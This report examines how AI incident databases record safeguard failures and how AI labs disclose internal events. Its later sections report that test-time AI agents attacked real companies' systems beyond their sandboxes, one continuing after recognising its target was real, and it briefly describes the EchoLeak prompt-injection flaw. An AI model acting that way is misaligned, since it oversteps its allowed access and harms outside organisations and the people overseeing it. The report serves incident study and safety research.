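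This boundary is sensible for an archive of harm, but it excludes tests that would help researchers study dependence between safeguards. In a test, the researchers choose the demands on the safeguards and know how many there were. The experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed and by Yang recorded joint failures and the successes needed to interpret them, but neither would qualify as an incident because no real person was in danger.

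The exclusion does not apply when a test harms someone outside the test, so AIID recorded the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as incident 1604.

All the guide's rules, including the exclusions, are defaults. Editors may depart from them if applying them strictly would make a record less accurate, less legible or less fair to the evidence. They should keep departures narrow and briefly explain the important ones.

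Some older AIID entries fall outside the current rules. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 12 matching entries for 2025, three of which were reports of safety tests. Those entries predate the second version of the guide, so they aren't evidence of how editors apply the current rules, but they do show that readers can't work out the archive's contents from the rules alone.

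The issue category also includes some of what the incident rules exclude. If the shop published an account of how its filter had blocked the assistant's mistake, an editor could keep it as an issue report. But editors write titles, descriptions and tags for incidents, whereas an issue report is a source document with its own title, author, date and text. Anyone looking for partial failures among issue reports would have to read through papers on theoretical attacks and general warnings about AI.

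### What an AIID record contains

Once an event qualifies, the editor chooses a baseline report to establish the basic facts. Atherton and McGregor rank the possible sources in this order:

1. A primary public document, such as a court filing, an official investigation or a company's own disclosure.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing and enough detail.
3. A specialised or local source with facts that are unavailable elsewhere.
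4. A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it.

Among sources of similar quality, editors prefer the earliest one that readers can open without paying. Ranking official investigations and company disclosures above news stories helps the study of safeguards, because investigations and disclosures are more likely to explain what failed. For the shop incident, however, the newspaper article may remain the only source.

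The editor then writes a description of about 500 characters. It covers what happened, how AI was involved, who suffered harm and any important immediate response. The shop's entry might read:

> On 4 May, a furniture shop's AI email assistant reportedly gave a customer's home address to a former partner who was posing as the customer. The man went to the address and threatened her. The assistant had treated the account as verified because of a software fault. The shop has suspended the assistant and apologised.

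That is about 320 characters. Adding "The shop's output filter and a staff reviewer both missed it" would bring it to about 380, so the limit leaves room to mention a joint failure, but nothing in the instructions prompts the editor to look for one. Five hundred characters would still be too few to explain what each safeguard was supposed to do, what information it had and why it failed.

Four fields accompany the description:

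| Field | What it contains | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever built or supplied the AI technology | The company that made the model |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever operated or used the system in the event | The furniture shop |
| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | The people, groups or institutions affected | The shop's customers |
| Implicated systems | The products, models, workflows and other systems involved | The assistant, and perhaps the filter |

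The last field comes closest to recording safeguards. An editor could list the filter there, but the tag would show only that the filter was involved, not whether it failed or raised the alarm. Similarly, if the developer field names two companies, it does not record which one built the filter, so a reader could not use it to check whether the assistant and the filter shared a supplier.

More detail may survive in the attached reports. The AIID keeps the full text of each source, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to preserve the wording and not to summarise it. Editors can also add a new report at any time. If the shop publishes a technical account of the failure in August, an editor can attach it to the May incident, and a reader could then learn about the wrong mark. (The AIID also uses separate classification schemes, one of which covers the causes of failures.)

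### How the OECD's monitor processes the news

The shop's story could reach the AIM without anyone submitting it. Event Registry, the monitor's news supplier, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and sends the OECD only the groups of articles, or "events", that it has tagged with AI-related concepts. An article that blamed the shop's "customer service software" and never mentioned AI might therefore never reach the OECD.

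GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, then removes tagged events that seem irrelevant, based on Event Registry's summary of each event. A larger model, GPT-4o, uses the remaining summaries to classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

The models next classify each article, this time using the article's own text. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the event takes the most common label among them. Suppose three newspapers cover the shop, and the models classify one article as an incident and the other two, which focus on the dangers of AI assistants in general, as hazards. The event becomes a hazard, even though a man threatened a woman at her home. If the models classify none of the articles as an incident or a hazard, the database leaves the event out.

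A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It uses the three top-ranked articles, each from a different outlet. The ranking depends on each outlet's standing in its own country. A trade magazine that discovered the wrong "verified" mark would probably rank below three national newspapers, and the summary would then omit its discovery.

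Finally, the software checks whether the monitor already has the event. It converts the new summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing summaries closest to it, and uses o3-mini to judge whether any of them belong with it. If none do, the monitor creates a new entry.

The process is highly selective. The OECD says about 1,000 AI-related events a day produce around 10 incidents or hazards, although a note further down the same page gives an average of 30. The monitor's growth fits the higher figure better. It had 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them around mid-2026, and roughly 5,000 more by December.

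The OECD's methodology page read the same in December 2026 as in September 2025. It named three models from 2024 and early 2025, so either the monitor still runs on those models or the page is out of date.

The page gives no error rates for these models. The OECD did publish some for the method it used until November 2024, which judged single sentences. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89% of the sentences that the old classifier flagged in a validation set were about AI incidents, and it caught 90% of the sentences in the set that were. Its precision in identifying the type of harm was only 57%. The OECD is reclassifying the older entries with the new method.

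### Details that arrive late

The AIM's pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old. It writes an event's summary when the event first enters the monitor, and adds new articles to the event for four days. The OECD chose the four-day period to capture the peak of media coverage, and warns that the software is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event.

Four days is a short time to find out why three safeguards failed. The first reports of the shop's case would probably describe the threat to the customer, while the shop might discover the wrong mark only after examining its software. If newspapers covered that discovery in August, the AIM might create a second entry for it. The final check for similar summaries could still combine the two entries, but the OECD's warning suggests that this often fails.

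For the same reason, Mengesha and colleagues think the AIM probably splits some incidents across several entries. They also found that some entries are composite stories, which describe a pattern rather than a single event.

The AIID also has composite entries, some of which cover many cases. Its editors can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident. In the search for chatbot conversations about self-harm, the 12 entries from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of those entries were composite stories, including one about OpenAI's statement on its users, which presumably accounts for most of the total.

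So neither database has one entry per demand. If the shop's assistant fails in one case and its filter fails in another, a reader could mistake a single entry covering both cases for a record of a joint failure.

### Hazards and partial failures

The AIM's categories come from OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which appeared in May 2024. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

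- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An *AI hazard* is one that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

Unlike the AIID's near-harm rule, the definition of a hazard has no condition about what prevented the harm. If the shop's assistant writes out an address and the filter blocks the reply, the event qualifies as a hazard because the assistant's malfunction could plausibly have led to an incident. It would also qualify if an employee or a passing technician had stopped the reply. In principle, the AIM can accept every partial failure that the AIID leaves out.

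In practice, it can accept only what the press reports, and a blocked email at a furniture shop is not news.

A circumstance can also count as a hazard even if no safeguard had to act, as with the plan for a data centre in orbit. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries, of which 5,312 were hazards. A researcher could not treat that number as a count of partial failures, or even of near misses, without reading the entries.

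### Would open submissions help?

The OECD has long planned to let people submit incidents directly. Its database would then at least not have to depend on journalists, since the shop could report its own blocked draft.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out for the OECD what such a submission should contain. It starts with 88 possible criteria from the AIM, the AIID, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal on product recalls. It keeps the 10 that appear in at least three of these sources and adds 19 others, for a total of 29.

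Seven of the form's 29 items are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The severity scale starts at "hazard", so the form can record events that caused no harm.

None of the 29 criteria asks which safeguards the system had, which of them failed or which of them worked. Four come close enough to reveal something about the shop:

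| Criterion | Possible answers | What the shop could report |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, human error and others, with room to explain | The assistant was a direct cause, the filter failed to act, and the employee made an error |
| Interaction of multiple AI systems | A checkbox and a short answer | The assistant passed its draft to the filter |
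| Maximum autonomy level | Four main levels, according to the human's role | A person had to approve some drafts |
| Actions taken | Prevention, mitigation, ceasing or remediation, with room to explain | The shop suspended the assistant and repaired the software |

The first of these is the most promising. Submitters can select several answers and explain each one, so a careful employee could describe the whole joint failure there. "Failure to act" even covers an AI system that did not detect a problem it was expected to handle. Perset and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that misses suspicious transactions.

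But the form would capture this information only if the submitter volunteered it. If two AI filters both missed the address, the submitter would select "failure to act" once, and that selection alone would not show how many filters had failed. A broken password check that involved no AI would have no obvious place on the form. If a filter had worked, the form would have no question about it.

Perset and colleagues designed the form for anyone to use, including members of the public, who would rarely know what safeguards a company had. They suggest that additional guidelines could ask people with privileged access about causes and mitigations, and they allow other organisations to adjust the form. The lack of questions about safeguards is therefore partly a deliberate choice to keep the form short, and a regulator could add such questions while still following the framework. The OECD's *Common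 reporting framework of AI Incidents*, an entry in its register of AI policies, lists the framework as active and non-binding.

When the OECD introduced the framework in *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, it promised to gradually add incidents from outside contributors to the AIM. In December 2026, 21 months after the framework's publication, the monitor's methodology page still described the open submission process as under development.

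### Which events get in

The table below shows how the current rules apply to two built-in safeguards, A and B. It separates joint failures by how they ended, because whether the AIID records one depends on what prevented the harm. Every "yes" also requires a public source, which for the AIM means news coverage.

| What happened | Does the AIID admit it as an incident? | Does the AIM admit it? | Is there a field for which safeguard failed? |
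|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both hold | No | Possibly, as a hazard | No, in either |
| A fails and B stops the harm | Not by default, but possibly as an issue | Yes, as a hazard | No, in either |
| B fails and A stops the harm | Not by default, but possibly as an issue | Yes, as a hazard | No, in either |
| Both fail and a third built-in safeguard stops the harm | Not by default, but possibly as an issue | Yes, as a hazard | No, in either |
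| Both fail and an outsider prevents the harm | Yes, as a near harm | Yes, as a hazard | No, in either |
| Both fail and harm follows | Yes | Yes, as an incident | No, in either |

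## What news-based records say about causes

Neither database has a field for failed safeguards. To find out which ones failed, a reader must check an entry's source articles or the cause labels that researchers added later.

### What a reporter can find out

A reporter covering the furniture shop could read the assistant's email, interview the customer and ask the police what happened at her home. That would establish that the assistant sent the address and that nothing the shop had in place stopped it. But the reporter would struggle to learn which safeguards the shop had, which were running that day, which the email passed through and in what order they failed.

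These details change how a researcher should count the event. Suppose the shop had turned off its filter that morning because it kept blocking harmless replies. The customer would have suffered the same harm and the article might read the same, but nobody would know how the filter would have judged this reply. Or if the employee reads only the drafts that the filter marks as doubtful, she never saw this one, and counting her as a third failure would exaggerate how often safeguards fail together.

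A company's answer does not always identify the cause of a failure. In one AIID case, an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, the developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model themselves. This reply does not establish whether the model, the hospital's settings or both were at fault.

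Courts can find out more about causes because they can make companies open their software to inspection. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It cut many people's hours drastically although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look. The algorithm had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

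Public accounts occasionally show several safeguards failing together. Hoffmann also describes how the testing company ETS used voice recognition software to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. ETS invalidated a flagged result only if two employees agreed. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have raised doubts about its accuracy. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.

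The two employees were safeguards against the software's mistakes, and in many cases both presumably failed. Hoffmann suspects automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If that is right, the software's flag was a common cause of both failures, like the wrong "verified" mark at the shop. Measuring how much the two reviewers' errors depended on each other would require each reviewer's separate verdict on each recording. According to Hoffmann, it is not even clear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices.

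### Which events the press picks up

*From Incidents to Insights*, by Richards, Benn and Zilka, is the fullest study of what the AIID's reports contain. They downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They accepted earlier critics' view that news reports seldom have enough technical detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake, and looked instead at how companies, victims and lawmakers react to AI harm.

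News-based records are a sample that several groups of people have filtered. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, pay more attention to some victims than to others, and miss harms that nobody has yet investigated or put into words. Contributors then submit only a very small fraction of what the press reports, almost all of it in English. The number of reports attached to an incident does not show how important it is, since a single contributor often supplies most of them. One contributor told researchers that they stopped adding reports when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

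This selection affects the causes recorded as well as the counts. Hoffmann expects the AIID to contain too many events that grab attention or fit current debates, such as the deliberate misuse of generative AI. It probably contains too few cases of what Hoffmann calls integration harm, in which a working system does damage because it does not suit the place where it is installed. A chart of causes in the AIID therefore partly reflects what interests journalists. A joint failure with a dull explanation, such as a wrong mark in a customer record, could easily be missing.

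The AIID's editors have tried to get the technical details from the companies. Since the start of 2023 they have tagged reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues read all 163 tagged reports, which were attached to 48 incidents. Only five were official responses that a responsible organisation had volunteered. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators, or quoted what a company had told a journalist or regulator who asked. No company appeared to have submitted a response to the database.

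The five official responses were not much help either, because none had the technical detail that another developer would need to learn from the failure. In one, Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse Nazis, and said it was working on a fix.

### The OECD's measure of attention

In its paper on trends in media-reported incidents, the OECD finds that some themes are taking up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. These shares measure attention, so if stories about deepfakes doubled while stories about privacy stayed level, privacy's share would fall even though people's data was no safer.

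According to a 2026 summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts (НРАТ), the paper treats press coverage and court rulings as indirect indicators that can give a partial picture of where incidents happened and what types they were. That claim is reasonable, but it does not extend to why the incidents happened.

Raw counts call for the same caution, because some of their growth may come from journalists writing more about AI. The monitor held about 16,133 entries at the end of June 2026. According to its front page, incidents were getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news.

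Entries in the OECD's AIM have no field for causes, even when the story is about safeguards. In June 2026 the AIM added a study in which researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that over half of the AI-driven child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube did not work as advertised. It recorded this as one incident of psychological harm to children.

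The entry's automatic explanation describes the features as "broken, missing, or easily bypassed". Researchers studying joint failure would have to separate these conditions, because a missing feature cannot fail when called on and a bypassed one may have worked as designed. They would also need to know whether several features had failed the same child.

### Adding causes afterwards

Several groups have classified the AIID's incidents. Of these classifications, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy deals most directly with causes. For each incident, an annotator records what the system was for, which technology it used and which technical failures led to the harm.

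The GMF handles uncertainty well. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", copy the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning. An annotator who knew about the shop's wrong mark could describe it in those notes. But the labels link each failure only to the system's goal and method, not to other failures, so a search of the labels would not find common causes.

Coverage is a bigger problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that annotators had applied the GMF to 188 of more than 750 incidents by September 2024. The GMF also suits only some incidents. For example, a deepfake that works as its maker wanted involves no technical failure. Deepfake video is now the most common purpose of the systems in the AIID, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a project that catalogues AI risks.

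The second scheme comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University where Hoffmann works. Its harm taxonomy covered 214 incidents in September 2024. In October 2025, when the database had passed 1,200 incidents, Hoffmann still gave the number covered as "more than 200". The taxonomy mainly describes the harm, for example whether it was tangible, who suffered it and in which sector. Annotators must establish that the AI was directly linked to the harm, but not why the AI went wrong.

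Hoffmann used these annotated cases to identify six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm. Because the cases were not a random sample, Hoffmann then tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents. Three mechanisms are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm. Hoffmann notes that several can operate at once and that one can enable another, as when somebody attacks a model's safeguards to misuse it.

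"Failure of human oversight" is the closest label in these schemes to joint failure, since it usually means that an AI system made an error and a person failed to stop it. None of the schemes has an equivalent category for errors that a filter or monitor fails to stop.

The MIT project's incident tracker covers the whole AIID because it uses a language model to classify incidents. Its "causal taxonomy" records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The tracker classifies about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment. The shop's leak would be classified as an unintentional, post-deployment event caused by an AI, as would most other accidents with a chatbot.

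The MIT AI Risk Repository's *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) introduced a fishbone diagram for each incident, in which possible causes branch off a spine that leads to the failure. It also added lists of ambiguities and alternative interpretations to help users spot analyses that needed another look.

A fishbone can hold many causes, but the model has to find them in the same articles that everyone else has. For the shop it might suggest weak identity checks, a poor filter and a careless reviewer, each on its own branch. All three would be plausible, and a reader would come away thinking that three separate things had gone wrong, when one wrong mark had misled all three layers. (The tracker's newer description of its MIT AI Risk Repository incident view mentions classifications, severity and confidence, but not causes.)

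The project says that its classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and it asks users to treat the patterns as indicative. A pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only 10 incidents. Even a large study of this kind could show only that the model classifies the articles as experts do, not that the articles identified the cause correctly.

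| Scheme | Can it hold several causes? | Can it mark them as linked? | How much of the AIID it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Yes, as known or potential failures | Only in the annotator's notes | 188 of 750+ incidents in September 2024 |
| CSET harm taxonomy | It describes harms rather than causes | No | 214 of 750+ in September 2024; "more than 200" of 1,200+ in October 2025 |
| Hoffmann's six mechanisms | Yes, they can overlap | In the discussion of a case, but not as a label | The CSET cases and a random sample of 200 |
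| MIT causal taxonomy | No, it gives one answer each for agent, intent and timing | No | All incidents |
| MIT fishbone diagrams | Yes | No, it only groups them by category | All incidents, as announced in June 2025 |

### One label and what it leaves out

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give an example of a GMF-style label in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. A chatbot made offensive remarks about minority groups, and the AIID listed the cause as "distributional bias", which roughly means that the model had learned from skewed data. They argue that an investigator with more information could be more precise and might find, for instance, that the instructions given to human raters had biased the training.

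The chatbot appears to be Tay (AIID incident 6), which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and which began posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages within a day. The label describes the model, so readers cannot tell from it whether Microsoft had a filter for Tay's posts, whether the filter was on, whether staff were watching the account, or how long they took to react.

The attached reports add a little detail. One of the five official responses, Microsoft's blog post about Tay, describes user studies that the company ran before inviting a larger audience. Those studies were a safeguard of a kind, but they did not prepare the company for what happened on Twitter. Someone searching the database by cause would not find out about them.

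"Distributional bias" would fit a chatbot with no safeguards, but also one whose output filter missed the same insults because the developer had trained the filter on the same skewed data. The first developer needs a filter, while the second already has one and needs a different kind.

### The records an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents, which use tools such as browsers and bank accounts to carry out tasks. They borrow from aviation the idea that an accident is the end of a chain of causes, and sort the links into three groups:

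- *System factors* are choices in how developers built the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools).
- *Contextual factors* are conditions around the agent, such as an ambiguous task, excessive access to tools or a web page with hostile instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in what the agent did, such as overlooking a warning or misunderstanding it. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

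To find out which factors mattered in an incident, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AIID and the AIM, which rely on news articles, do not collect these.

The list was not drawn up to study joint failure, but it suits the purpose well, mostly because Ezell and colleagues want a separate log for every component, including filters and other guardrails. Applied to the furniture shop, it would answer the questions that defeated the reporter:

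| Question about the shop | Where an investigator could find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which safeguards did it have? | System documentation |
| Which were on that day? | Configuration records and change logs |
| Which did the reply reach, and in what order? | Time-stamped inputs and outputs of each component |
| Did they rely on the same thing? | Component logs, and records of the accounts and data that the tools used |

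Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Copilot's scaffolding did not catch the hostile input or the harmful output.

This looks like a joint failure, but the design of the scaffolding is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether two separate checks failed, one check was supposed to do both jobs, or one of the checks did not exist. They also cannot judge how well Microsoft's repair dealt with the cause. Public advisories described what the attack could do but left out the details that would have explained why it worked.

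Logs also contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted versions and that companies keep the full logs for investigators who ask. This only works if companies keep the logs long enough. When the paper appeared, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. Under a 30-day rule, a shop that began investigating its May leak in August would find that the logs had been deleted.

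Some gaps would remain even with good intentions and strict laws. The AIID's *Lessons for Editors* warns that logs can be inadequate, corrupted or maliciously destroyed. It adds that a causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise, which no log records. A model's written reasoning can also mislead, since it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues also aim to explain individual incidents. Following their advice would show why the shop's three layers failed in May, but it would not provide the logs from ordinary days that are also needed to measure dependence between the layers.

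### What the databases are good for

The databases are still useful for studying causes, because they are good at showing large changes in what people report. TIME found that reports of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022, and that since 2023 deepfake video had accounted for more incidents than self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. An eightfold rise is a good reason to investigate, though a shift in journalists' interests may explain part of it. The AI Incident Database's own analysis of its reports found that coverage of robots declined significantly after 2018, and suggested such a shift as an explanation.

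The databases also provide lower bounds. Hoffmann counts at least eleven AIID incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest. If the entries are accurate and describe separate events, unreported cases can only raise that number. Likewise, the visa case is at least one example of joint failure, however unusual it may be, because requiring two people to agree did not prevent mistakes on a large scale.

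The best argument for the AIID is that its editors can attach documents to an incident at any time. Most are news stories, but some are legal allegations or other public disclosures. One thorough document can be enough to identify a common cause, even without a count of demands. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the safety researcher Carl Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae used regulators' investigation reports as well as press coverage, and he identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural.

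Most AIID incidents have had no such investigation. If even a few dozen had, researchers would have a list of real common causes to test for, but they still would not know how often each one disables several safeguards at once.

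## Why events inside AI laboratories go unreported

Before selling its model to the furniture shop, the developer might have tested it on 10,000 dishonest emails about invented customers. If the model wrote out an address in 1,000 drafts and the filter blocked 900 of them, the developer would have recorded 900 partial failures and 100 joint failures. Those counts are much of what it needs to measure dependence. But because the customers are invented, the failures would not produce any customer complaints for a newspaper to report.

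Nobody has counted how many partial failures happen inside AI laboratories compared with outside, but most probably happen inside, during training, testing and internal use. Developers try out risky behaviour before release, often with some safeguards switched off, and an automated test can call on a safeguard more times in a day than a shop would in a year. Yet the MIT tracker labels hardly any of the AIID's incidents as pre-deployment.

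Incident databases do record a few internal events. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists incident 1803, in which an OpenAI research agent reportedly compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers during an evaluation. That incident has one report, while three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems have 16 reports each.

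### Lawsuits and attackers

McGregor attributes much of the silence to liability. Anyone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and AI incident databases list harms. Plaintiffs can also demand a company's documents through legal discovery, so a frank account of what went wrong could become evidence against the company that wrote it. The companies that best understand their failures therefore have a strong reason not to write them down. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result.

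Records of precursors are especially awkward. If the shop's files show that an employee noticed a wrong "verified" mark in March, the customer whose address leaked in May could use them to argue that the shop knew about the fault and did nothing.

The argument is plausible, but McGregor does not measure how many records companies avoid creating. He notes that many companies collect "incident analogues", such as bug reports, user complaints and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without mentioning harm. Some of these presumably describe partial failures.

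He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could well make products safer, but it might also remove the information that a study of dependence needs. The shop's engineers might be told to make the filter check identities separately, with no record that the wrong mark had misled three layers at once.

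Disclosure can also help attackers, particularly when it reveals a common cause. If the shop announced that a wrong mark gets a request past all its safeguards, the next impostor would know to concentrate on the mark. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) promised a lightly redacted transcript of one breach but withheld those of the others to protect the affected organisations. These risks are a fair reason to delay and redact reports but a weaker reason to publish nothing, since security researchers have long had procedures for warning the affected company first and the public later.

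### Failures that the developer missed

A company cannot report an event it has not noticed. Anthropic's breaches happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied the environment. Anthropic's prompt told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

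In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

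The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and had identified all three by the next day. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to a breach. These figures do not give a failure rate for the safeguards, because Anthropic does not say how many runs had a working internet connection, or how often a model got online and left other people's systems alone. Runs of the second kind would be partial failures, because the isolation failed and the model's training prevented the harm. Anthropic probably has records of them.

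### How long disclosure took

In May, Google's Gemini model also got into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular. Varghese and Cai, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, report that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. According to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google detected the breaches in July. It confirmed them on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* published the story.

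In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that OpenAI gave no notification until 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

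According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and says it delayed telling the agencies because it wanted to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It eventually notified them in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, which staff read the next day.

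| | Anthropic's evaluations | Gemini test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | From April 2026 | May 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| Developer's discovery | 23–24 July | July | Mid-August |
| Notice to those affected | From 27 July | By 18 September | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 30 July | 18 September | 24 September |
| Who disclosed it, and why | Anthropic, after a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | *The Wall Street Journal*, followed by Google's confirmation | Albanese, after OpenAI had investigated and notified the agency |
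| From event to discovery | 12–16 weeks for the earliest breach | 4–13 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| From discovery to public disclosure | 6 days | 7–11 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Does the account name failed safeguards? | Yes, several | In part | In part |

Anthropic published within a week of finding out, so nearly all of its delay came before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would hardly have shortened that delay. Google and OpenAI, however, each knew for weeks before the public did.

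The discoveries also had a common origin. The Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic's review and led OpenAI to re-examine earlier activity, where it found the Medicare breach. Irregular says it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, which may be how Google learned of the Gemini breaches. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion, all three cases might still be unknown.

Three cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, and the table can only include delays that have ended. These breaches also reached other organisations, so the developers had somebody to notify. When an agent escapes its sandbox but a firewall keeps it inside the developer's network, there is no outside victim to notify or to make a complaint.

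The databases' dates are a poor guide to disclosure delays. The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates the three Anthropic incidents 30 July, the day of disclosure, so a delay calculated from that date would be zero. Its entry for the Medicare breach instead uses the date of the event, 18 June. The OECD's AIM dates its entry on the Anthropic breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), 1 September.

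### Which safeguards the companies named

Anthropic's account is the most useful of the three because it distinguishes safeguards that failed from safeguards that were never in use:

- The isolation from the internet failed because of the wrong configuration.
- The models had their usual safety training. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it. The third model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, though only after breaking in.
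- Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, because these tests measure what a model can do without them.
- Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the test logs and a careful check of every internet connection beforehand could have exposed the problem sooner.

The first two look like a joint failure with a common cause. The misunderstanding with Irregular left the connection open and also made Anthropic's prompt false, so the models had good reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a correct prompt might have changed the models' behaviour, but it had no controlled comparison to test this. Outsiders would not have known to raise the question without Anthropic's account.

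Irregular may also be a common cause of breaches across several laboratories. Its spokesperson told Varghese and Cai that the Gemini breaches involved the same issue that had affected other laboratories, and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed similar incidents linked to the firm. The AIID has separate entries for Anthropic's three breaches and for one by a Meta model. A researcher who counted these as four independent test-environment failures could be badly wrong.

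The other two accounts give less information. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Irregular admits that it left internet access available by mistake, and Google says that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. So the isolation failed, and the model's training took effect only after Gemini had reached a real company, but the article does not mention whether anyone was monitoring the test.

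In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the agency how its model had made the server run instructions through a public interface without a password, which identifies a weakness in the portal. The Australian government's own monitoring also missed the intrusion, and Albanese has promised to investigate why.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to describe in their filings the risks that matter to investors, and can face legal liability for misleading them. If these filings covered AI failures well, researchers would depend less on journalists and voluntary statements.

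In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIM and AIAAIC, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had ever mentioned that type of risk.

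In half of the cases, the company had never warned investors about that kind of AI harm. That share fell from 68% of incidents in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so companies now warn investors about many more kinds of harm. But they rarely describe actual incidents, and they reported only 33 of the 1,901 (1.7%) themselves.

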